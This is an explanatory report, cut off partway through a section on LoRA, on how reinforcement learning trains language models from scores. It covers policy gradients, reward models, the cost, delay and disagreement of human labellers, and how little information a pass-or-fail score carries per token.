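# The cost and sparsity of human feedback in reinforcement learning of language models

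## How does a language model learn from scores?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning in a much smaller phase of training. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A training run repeats this many thousands of times, with a new score each time.

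A program can score answers to some prompts, but many others need a human judge. Human feedback is costly because people read slowly and must be paid. It is also sparse, because a score for a whole answer, whether from a person or a program, is a single number for a text that may run to thousands of words. The score does not show which parts of the text were good.

### Tokens and the policy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

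$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before that position. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training changes. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses "policy" both for the rule that picks the next action and for the distribution over whole answers, two uses that the product above connects.

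### One turn of the training loop

Take the prompt "A train leaves at 14:45 and arrives at 17:10. How many minutes does the journey take?" The correct answer is 145. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The current policy generates several answers, say four. Sampling is random, so they differ.
2. Each answer gets a reward, the number that training tries to raise. Let it be 1 if the final figure is 145 and 0 if not, and suppose that only one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0.
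3. The average, 0.25, is a rough estimate of what this policy earns on this prompt. Subtracting it from each reward gives each answer's advantage: +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. Training changes $\theta$ a little, so that the tokens of the right answer become more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

Then the updated policy generates new answers and the loop repeats. Researchers call data on-policy when the current policy generated it.

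In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Nathan Lambert shows that the core of this takes a few lines of code, and that the common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage and how they limit the size of an update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), for instance, also divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards within the group, which turns the advantages above into about +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert gives 256 to 1,024 prompts as a typical batch for one common algorithm. With 512 prompts per batch, eight answers per prompt and one update per batch, a thousand updates require about four million scores.

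### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)$. For a single prompt this is the sum, over every possible answer, of the answer's probability times its reward $R(x,y)$. Nobody can list every possible answer. But calculus supplies an identity, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, that rewrites the gradient of this sum as an average over answers drawn from the policy, and a handful of samples can estimate an average. The result is the policy gradient:

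$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ A(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

- $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the gradient: one number per parameter, which together give the direction of change that raises expected reward fastest.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}$ means the average over prompts and over answers that the policy samples.
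- $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, $R(x,y) - b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the reward expected for that prompt.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely at its place in the answer.
- The sum over $t$ appears because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

Using $A$ in place of $R$ makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every answer's score does not, on average, push the policy in any direction.

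In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the formula in the same prompt-and-answer notation and notes that the reward may come from a model of human preferences, a unit test or another checking program. The learning rule is the same for every source of reward.

$A(x,y)$ stands outside the sum in the formula, so one number multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer. Suppose one of the wrong answers reads: "From 14:45 to 16:45 is 120 minutes. From 16:45 to 17:10 is 35 minutes. 120 + 35 = 155." The first sentence is true, the second is false (the gap is 25 minutes), and the third correctly adds the wrong number. The update multiplies the gradients of all three sentences by −0.25, so it pushes down the probability of the true sentence as well as the false one. A token to which the policy already gave a probability of 0.99 typically has a much smaller gradient than one at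 0.2, but this difference reflects the policy's confidence, not the location of the mistake. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer earned its reward.

This is ordinary practice. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, describe current methods for training on checkable problems as assigning "a single outcome reward uniformly across all tokens". Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls this uniform treatment a crude approximation but says it works for shorter answers. But answers are often long. Zhang puts them at around 500 tokens for easy school mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

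Some algorithms give each token its own advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard choice, trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in the answer, and calculates token-level advantages from changes in that prediction. The judgment of quality still comes only once, at the end, so these advantages rely on the network's estimates. A reward given only at the end is called sparse, and one given at many points within the answer, such as after each line of reasoning, is called dense.

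### Four kinds of feedback on one prompt

A developer could collect other kinds of feedback on the train question besides a 1 or a 0. Suppose answer A is the one above, which ends in 155, and answer B is "17:10 minus 14:45 is 2 hours 25 minutes, so 145 minutes."

**A demonstration** is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate, such as "15 minutes to 15:00, then 120 to 17:00, then 10 more, so 145." Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict good answers token by token. Its gradient is the sum in the formula above, with the advantage fixed at 1 and the person's text in place of a sampled answer. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require scores, but someone must be able to write the answer.

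**A preference label** is a judgment of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Here a person reads A and B and picks B. A core intuition behind the method, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. If both answers had been wrong, the label would record only which was less bad. Labelling forms often ask for degrees of preference, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training on them.

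**A step-by-step mark** is a verdict on each part of the reasoning. For answer A, a marker would mark the first sentence right and the middle one wrong. The final sum is harder to mark because the addition is correct but the total is wrong, so the marking instructions have to cover such cases. Researchers call feedback on each step process supervision, and feedback on the final result alone outcome supervision.

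**A pass or fail from a program** is outcome supervision that needs no person at the time of scoring. The program extracts the last number from the answer and compares it with 145, so answer A fails and answer B passes. Such a program is called a verifier. Verifiers for computer code usually run tests.

Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists other forms of feedback, including a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user, good or bad marks on individual tokens, and written critiques. The last two carry more information but are harder to collect, and Lambert reports that developers do not often use them.

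### From comparisons to scores

A preference label names a winner, while the policy gradient needs a number for each answer, including answers that no person has ever compared. Developers bridge the gap with a reward model, which is a model trained on judgments to predict the score an answer would get. The usual link between comparisons and scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. Then the probability that a person prefers B to A is

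$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people would choose B 69% of the time. If the person labeling the pair chose B, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37, and training widens the gap with a push proportional to $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. If the person chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.31$, about 1.17, and training narrows the gap with a push proportional to 0.69. A label that contradicts the prediction therefore moves the scores more than one that confirms it. Over many labels, the gap settles where the predicted share of choices for B matches the share in the data. If three in four people prefer B, that gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

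The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero. This doesn't affect reinforcement learning, because the advantage subtracts the expected reward for the prompt, which also rises by 10.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives each answer one score, which ranks all answers in a single order, and people's preferences may not fit such an order. Lambert points out that preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and in complicated cases can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The reward model also has to combine accuracy, tone, length and taste in the same score.

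Once trained, a reward model can score new answers without further human work. Two other substitutes for human raters don't need training on comparisons. An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade answers, and a verifier checks an answer by running a program. In this report, "automatic scorer" means any of the three.

### Price, delay and sparsity

Discussions of human feedback often run together three constraints that can occur separately.

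Each additional human judgment takes labour and costs money, which limits how many a developer can buy. Preference labels can cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars in total.

Delay is the time between the model writing an answer and the judgment reaching the training run. In the contracts that Lambert describes, an outside company delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. If training continues while the labels are being collected, they apply to answers from an earlier version of the model. Lambert counts the need for on-policy labels, meaning labels on the current model's answers, as one of the two main difficulties with preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it. Delay matters less for demonstrations, because people write them and they do not depend on the current model's answers.

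Sparsity is how little information a judgment carries relative to the length of the answer, and it doesn't depend on who judges. A verifier may check a 20,000-token solution immediately and at almost no cost, but it returns only a single pass or fail. Although a demonstration is expensive and slow to write, it gives the model a target at every token. A thumbs-up from a user costs the developer little, but it comes only after people have started using the model, and it carries no more information than the verifier's result.

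Fixing one constraint can leave the others unchanged. Hiring more labellers shortens the delay but doesn't make each judgment cheaper. A standard reward model makes each additional score cheaper and faster to get, but it still produces only one number per answer for the policy to learn from.

The phrase "per-step feedback" can cause the same confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean collecting new scores at every training step, which is expensive and slow. It can also mean scoring every reasoning step within an answer, which is a way to address sparse feedback. From here on, "step" means a reasoning step, and "update" means one pass through the training loop.

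## Why is it slow and expensive for people to score generated text?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems by reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the training run consisted of 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 answers per question. To score the run by hand, people would have had to score 512 answers per update, or 5,324,800 in total.

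Automated verifiers scored the answers. But suppose DeepSeek had been training the model on a task that no program can check, such as explaining chemistry to teenagers, and had asked people to read and score every answer.

### Scoring one run by hand

English averages about four tokens for every three words, and an adult reads roughly 250 words a minute. An answer of 500 tokens, Zhang's figure for easy school mathematics, therefore takes about a minute and a half just to read once, and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes half an hour.

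| | 500-token answers | 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| One update (512 answers) | 12.8 hours | 256 hours |
| Whole run (5.3 million answers) | 133,120 hours | 2,662,400 hours |
| Working years of 2,000 hours | 67 | 1,331 |

DeepSeek's 512 graphics processors (GPUs) finished the whole run, including generating the answers, scoring them and updating the model, in about 198 hours.

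The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, so the work of scoring this run by hand would probably fall between the two columns. Some answers could have taken much longer to score, because after update 8,200 DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens, which would take more than three hours to read.

A marker who had the correct result could check only the last line of each answer. At five seconds an answer, the run would take about 7,400 hours, or a little under four working years. But a program can usually make the same comparison, so this shortcut mostly saves time on tasks that don't need people. It doesn't work for an essay or a legal memo, whose quality can't be judged from the last line.

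### Why more raters don't remove the wait

People can't score the 5.3 million answers all at once, because the answers are generated in batches and the scores on each batch change the policy that generates the next. Nobody can start on the next batch early, so each round takes at least as long as one judgment, however many people are working. If all the answers were available at the start, 10,000 people could score the short ones in two working days.

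DeepSeek's training run had 650 rounds, each of which generated 8,192 answers and used them for 16 updates. A round took about 18 minutes on its computers. If 8,192 raters each took 90 seconds to score one short answer per round, hand scoring would add only about 16 hours to the run. But all 8,192 raters would have to be on duty day and night, each working for 90 seconds and then waiting 18 minutes for the next answer.

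A staff of 512 is easier to imagine. Each person would score 16 answers per round, which would take 24 minutes. Over 650 rounds, the scoring would add 260 hours, which is longer than the original run. Leaving the GPUs idle for those hours would cost about $266,000 at the rental price that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes, $2 per GPU per hour. The computing for the run cost $202,000 at the same price.

With 10,000-token answers, 16 answers fill an eight-hour day. The run would then take 650 working days, or about two and a half years.

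Even these cases assume that raters are available whenever the model needs scores. In the commercial arrangements described earlier, labels arrive once a week, so 650 rounds would take twelve and a half years. Developers who buy human labels therefore use far fewer rounds. Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Between deliveries, a reward model trained on the labels collected so far has to supply the scores.

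If the developer keeps updating the policy while waiting for labels, some of the labels they paid for cover mistakes the policy no longer makes, and its new mistakes go unlabeled until the next batch arrives.

### What a judgment costs in 2026

Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Linking 16 answers to one question in a single ranking takes at least 15 comparisons, so the DeepSeek example would need nearly as many comparisons as answers. Labels for the whole run would cost about $5 million at $1 each and about $50 million at $10 each, or roughly 25 to 250 times the cost of the computing.

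These prices are for text that many educated people can judge, and specialists cost more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, lists rates that recruiters advertised for AI training work in October 2026. The table converts them into wages per judgment, using the two reading times above.

| Specialist | Advertised rate per hour | 1.5-minute judgment | 30-minute judgment |
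|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | up to $120 | $3 | $60 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $4.25 | $85 |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | $10 | $200 |

An AI company that hires through an intermediary pays more than the wage. Mercor, one of the largest intermediaries, recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to judge and improve the output of AI models. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to these contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the company's finances. If that average held for every job, the client would pay about $600 an hour for the lawyer who earns $400.

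Reading time is also a poor guide to how long expert judgments take. The best evidence comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI evaluation built from the everyday work of 44 occupations. An average task takes a professional seven hours and comes with reference files, as many as 17 in the published part of the set. Experts from the same occupation ranked two or more finished pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At the rates in the table, that is at least $120 to $400 in wages, far more than Lambert's $1.

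Much of a labeller's time goes on reading material other than the answer. A person can't judge a summary of a contract without knowing the contract. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) is an extreme case, because it trained models to summarise whole novels. Two people read each of the 40 books in its final evaluation, and a 100,000-word book takes nearly seven hours to read before any judging can start. That was far too slow for training, so the project split the books into passages and had labellers judge each short summary against the text that the model had been given. With less to read, people could compare two summaries in a third of the time it took to write one.

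### What a developer pays for besides labels

Lambert puts the price of a smaller six-week contract for preference data at about $500,000. At $1 to $10 per label, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels, not all of which will be usable. Even if they all were, they would cover only 1% to 9% of the answers in DeepSeek's run.

Suppliers of human labels have a limited workforce and favour large or well-known customers, so a new buyer may have to wait. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the buyer has to reserve labellers weeks ahead. If a buyer decides partway through to collect the data later, it often can't move the booking because the supplier has already scheduled staff for it.

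The buyer and supplier then agree on written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents that cover priorities and corner cases. This detail is necessary because labellers can interpret "better" differently. One may prefer a short correct answer and another a longer one with an explanation, so the instructions must specify which to prefer. When the first deliveries show that labellers have read a rule in different ways, the developer has to rewrite it, and labels made under the old wording may be inconsistent with the new ones.

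For this reason, the first weeks of a contract go largely to calibration, and buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. They hope the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five, but it doesn't always. A team doing this for the first time may reach the final weeks with a model it has little confidence in, and still have to pay people to compare that model's answers. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model. If a developer discards a third of the labels it buys, each usable label costs 50% more.

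Recruitment adds a cost per person rather than per label. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and professional recognition. The experts they chose averaged 14 years of experience. Each also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A developer can spread that expense over thousands of judgments if the expert stays, but recruiting someone who leaves after ten may cost more than the judging itself.

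### How often labellers disagree

Two qualified people who compare the same answers often choose differently. In *GDPval*, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Labellers who had read the same novel agreed on the relative quality of model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

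Experts can also agree almost perfectly. *MKA* (2026), another set of professional tasks for AI models, had three raters judge whether work met each criterion on a list. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. The criteria were factual: whether a computed value fell within a tolerance, whether a required field was present, whether the formatting followed an explicit rule. The *GDPval* experts made an overall choice, often weighing style, structure, appearance and relevance along with correctness. Most of the gap between 71% agreement in *GDPval* and 99.8% in *MKA* probably comes from what the raters had to decide, not from how good they were.

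The usual remedy for disagreement is to collect several labels on the same comparison and take the majority. A simple model shows how many that takes. Assume that one of the two answers really is better, that each labeller picks it with probability $p$, and that labellers make their mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

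Under the model, an agreement rate of 71% corresponds to $p \approx 0.82$, so about one label in six is wrong. With three labels, the majority is right if at least two are right, which has probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 92%. The other values in the table come from the same kind of calculation.

| Agreement between two people | One label right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
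|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (*GDPval*) | 82% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| 80% (book summaries) | 89% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |
| 99.8% (*MKA*) | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A developer who wants labels that are right 95% of the time needs three people per comparison for the book summaries and five for the professional work. Five hour-long judgments at $120 to $400 an hour cost $600 to $2,000 in wages, and they show only which of two pieces of work is better. Patwardhan and colleagues used only three graders per comparison. They took three samples from each model on each of 220 tasks, so each model required 1,980 judgments. At an hour each, that is about one person's working year, though an expert who ranked several pieces at one sitting would have needed less time.

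The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that every comparison is equally hard. An agreement rate of 71% would also result if everyone agreed on 42% of the comparisons and chose at random on the other 58%. One label would then be enough for each comparison in the first group, and no number of labels would settle those in the second. Real data presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. A sensible buyer would collect two labels per comparison first and pay for more only where they differ.

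In some close comparisons, neither answer is better and people want different things. The useful quantity is then the share of people who prefer each answer, which is also what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. When opinion is evenly split, estimating that share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 labels, which would be too expensive to collect for every comparison. A reward model partly avoids this problem because it is fitted to many different comparisons at once, so independent errors partly cancel out.

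Collecting more labels does not cancel errors that labellers share. Lambert lists several that are common in preference data, including preferences for longer answers, for certain formatting, and for answers that flatter the user or agree with what the user already believes. If most people favour longer answers even when they are worse, a fifth label will usually repeat the mistake of the first four. Shared mistakes also raise the agreement rate, which makes the labels look better.

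### Is human data the main expense?

In 2025 it became common to hear that people had replaced computers as the costly part of training a leading model. The best-known estimate comes from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, and the publicly reported computing costs of leading models released that year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2). Total revenue was about 3.1 times the total computing cost.

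The two totals cover different things. The revenue figure includes everything customers paid these companies for in 2024, including evaluations, discarded batches, labels for models that were never released, and work for customers who developed none of the six models. The computing figure covers only the final training run of each model. Zhu and Kang state in a footnote that it excludes data centre construction and the research that comes before training. That research includes the experiments and failed runs through which a developer learns how to train the final model. A like-for-like comparison of a year's spending on labelling with a year's spending on computing would give a lower ratio, possibly well below one. However, the revenue figure also understates labelling costs somewhat, because it omits people whom AI developers employ directly.

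Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They say the 88-fold figure mostly reflects the growth of Mercor, which was then very young, and they don't expect such rates to last. The figure is very unlikely to describe the whole market. Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, and dividing even a much larger total by 88 would put the combined 2023 revenue of all labelling companies at only a few tens of millions of dollars.

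Zhu and Kang avoid the mismatch in two case studies of single models. Training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a small project that trained a model to write database queries, spent $360 on computing and used 600 annotations, which they value at $60,000. They note that even if their data prices are ten times too high, the data would still cost more than the computing in both cases.

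But $100 is the price of commissioning an example from a person, and developers often don't have to do that. DeepSeek's run made 10,400 updates of 32 questions each and went through the question set 1.6 times, so the set held about 208,000 questions. At $100 each, they would have cost $21 million, about a hundred times the $202,000 of computing. DeepSeek took its mathematics problems from competitions held before 2023. People had already written and solved those problems for other reasons, at someone else's expense. Zhu and Kang's method measures what it would cost to replace the human work in a training set, which can be far more than the developer paid for it.

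One version of the sceptical view of human data, from 2026, is that AI companies spend little on it compared with what they spend on researchers and, above all, on computing for experiments. Spending on human data here means paying experts to write or label individual examples, not funding research into better ways of producing data. On this view, AI progress would slow by less than 25% if each company had to limit such spending to about $100 million a year.

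Three further claims support the 25% estimate. First, AI models are good at generating training data and tasks, so they can take over much of the work. Second, most labelling calls for decent general judgment and doesn't require the labeller to know more than the model does. Third, training in one field carries over to others. Models have kept improving at mathematics and computer security although, as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic, for one, has not hired large numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data. The estimate is a judgment and doesn't come from any published budget or experiment.

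The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Two years earlier, its revenue was $10 million, according to Hornstein's *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) cites the company's co-chief executive as saying that revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If two-thirds of the half-year's revenue went to contractors, Mercor paid professionals about $400 million in six months to judge and improve the work of AI models.

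Growth like this is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' belief that direct spending on human data isn't rising very fast, unless Mercor has mainly taken business from its competitors. It also shows that a cap of $100 million a year would be a real restriction. Makers of general-purpose AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue for the half-year, or about $559 million. Mercor has told investors that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. If it had eleven or fewer such customers, at least one must have paid it more than $50 million in six months. The largest buyers probably paid Mercor well over that, not counting what they paid other suppliers.

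The sceptical estimate therefore implies that the biggest developers could cut their spending on human data by half or more and lose less than a quarter of their speed. That could be true, because developers get the most valuable labels first and would drop the least useful ones if they had less money. Zhu and Kang's ratio isn't enough to tell, because a high cost doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without the last half of the data.

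Mercor's revenue is also an uncertain measure of what companies pay specifically for scores. It covers evaluation as well as training. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds copies of business software in which AI models can practise. Some of the money that once went to judging single answers now goes to building tasks and tests that a program can score repeatedly.

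## How much can one score for a whole answer teach?

A rater who spends 90 seconds on an answer reads several hundred words and returns one word, "pass" or "fail". In information theory, the amount of information that word can carry depends on how often the model was already succeeding.

### Counting in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. In general, an outcome with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so an outcome with probability one eighth carries 3 bits and a certain outcome carries none.

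Let $p$ be the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at a prompt that succeed. A pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and happens with probability $p$. A fail carries $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits and happens with probability $1-p$. The average information in a score is therefore

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

In the train example, one answer in four was right. A pass therefore carries 2 bits of information and a fail about 0.42, for an average of 0.81 bits per score. The average peaks at 1 bit when half the attempts succeed and falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%, because the score becomes more predictable.

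The table compares this with the information gained from seeing the right answer, assuming that the prompt has $1/p$ equally likely candidate answers and only one is right. A guess then passes with probability $p$, and the right answer carries $-\log_2 p$ bits.

| Pass rate | Bits in a pass-or-fail score | Bits in the right answer | Scores that carry as much as one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
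| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 874 |

A score gives as much information as the right answer when there are only two candidates, since ruling out one identifies the other. If there are a thousand candidates, a failing score still leaves 999.

When a question has only one right answer, that answer carries on average at least as much information as a score, because anyone who has seen it can mark the model's attempt without help. Scores can seem more informative for a model that is already good, because $-\log_2 p$ drops below $H(p)$ when the pass rate is above one half. At 0.9, for instance, the values are 0.15 and 0.47 bits. But the two aren't directly comparable, since $-\log_2 p$ is the surprise in one particular case and $H(p)$ is an average over all cases.

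### What noise does to a preference label

A preference label between two answers has two possible values, so it can't carry more than 1 bit either, and the judge's mistakes reduce that. Suppose one answer is better, each was equally likely to be the better one, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time. Before the label arrives, the uncertainty about which is better is 1 bit. Afterwards it is $H(0.75)$, the uncertainty of a 75:25 bet, which is about 0.81 bits, so the label carried about 0.19 bits. In general, a label from a judge who is right with probability $c$ carries $1 - H(c)$ bits.

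| How often the judge is right | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 82% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 |

A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies almost three times as much information per label as one who is right 75% of the time.

A label from a judge who is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits, so at $1 to $10 a label, each bit costs at least $5 to $53. The *GDPval* experts have an estimated accuracy of 82% and take an hour or more per comparison, so a bit from them costs roughly $375 to $1,250 in wages. A $500,000 contract buys 50,000 to 500,000 of the 0.19-bit labels, which together hold at most 1 to 12 kilobytes of judgment. A reward model fitted to those labels can score millions of answers, but its scores can't contain more information about what the raters want than the labels did, apart from what the model had already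 learned from other text.

Inattention is one source of noise, and it can bias a reward model as well as make the labels less informative. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a model in which a judge's level of attention multiplies the gap between two answers' scores before the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into a probability. With no attention, the labels are random, and no number of them can show which answer is better. A judge who pays half attention to a gap of 0.8 picks the better answer 60% of the time, as a fully attentive judge would with a gap of 0.4. A reward model fitted to the half-attentive judge's labels would therefore underestimate the difference in quality.

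### One bit for ten thousand tokens

The model has to generate a whole answer to earn each score. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much a model learns per unit of computation in this kind of training and in pretraining, the initial phase in which it learns to predict existing text.

During pretraining, a model gets a target at every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits before the model has learned anything, and about 11 once it has learned how common each token is. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

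A reasoning model in 2025 commonly wrote more than 10,000 tokens before it reached a result, so a pass-or-fail score gave it less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Software tasks that would take a person an hour or two needed far more text. Ord guessed a million output tokens per attempt, which lowers the rate to less than 1 bit per million tokens. Compared with a rate of 3 bits per token, reinforcement learning then delivers between 30,000 and 3 million times less information per token.

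The figure of 3 bits per token is probably too high. Ord checks it against the size of GPT-4, assuming a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and ten trillion training tokens, which gives 3 bits per token. But in practice networks store much less than 30 bits per parameter. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, cites a measurement of about 2 bits, which would reduce the estimate to 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still provide about 2,000 times as much information per token as a single score for a 10,000-token answer.

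A large fixed ratio of computing to feedback means that reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing, but each further tenfold increase need not yield less than the last. It does yield less when answers grow longer during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers lengthened roughly in step with the number of updates. With that kind of growth, total computing increases with the square of the number of updates, so a hundred times as much computing produces only ten times as many scores.

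### When almost every attempt fails

On a hard task, each pass-or-fail score carries almost no information, far less than the one bit it could carry, so the length of the answer matters more. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 512 answers has about a 0.5% chance of containing a single pass. At 1 in 100, all 16 answers in a group for one question fail 85% of the time. Every reward in such a group equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

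A well-known argument from 2025 goes further, claiming that reinforcement learning spends most of its computing at pass rates too low for scores to be informative. It assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computing, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 10 to near certainty. On that assumption, scores are informative only for a short period at the end of training. The assumption is doubtful, though scores carry little information at low pass rates either way. Its advocates derive it from the power laws that describe pretraining, but under a power law each tenfold step would take a fixed multiple of the computing used for the one before, so the last step would take most of the computing.

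In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only a final layer and each prompt has exactly one right answer. They prove that the number of scores needed for training grows roughly as $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the starting model's probability of giving the right answer. If the starting model does no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, if an answer has 20 positions with ten choices at each, there are $10^{20}$ possible answers, and a score for the whole answer can do little more than rule them out one by one. A check after every token would let the model find the right token for each position in turn, in about 200 guesses. Real prompts are usually easier than this worst case, because many different answers pass and practice on one prompt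 helps with others.

Developers can also choose prompts that the model solves about half the time and move to harder ones as it improves, or use demonstrations to lift a pass rate that is near zero. In board games, a program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games however strong it becomes. High pass rates are harder to avoid. A business that wants to raise a model's success rate from 99% to 99.9% has to train it on tasks where each score provides an average of 0.08 bits or less, as Ord points out for reliability training in general.

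### A very small add-on is enough

If the scores carry little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store all of it. Schulman and colleagues tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original model and trains a compact correction to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 correction is the product of one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. A correction of rank $r$ is the sum of $r$ such products.

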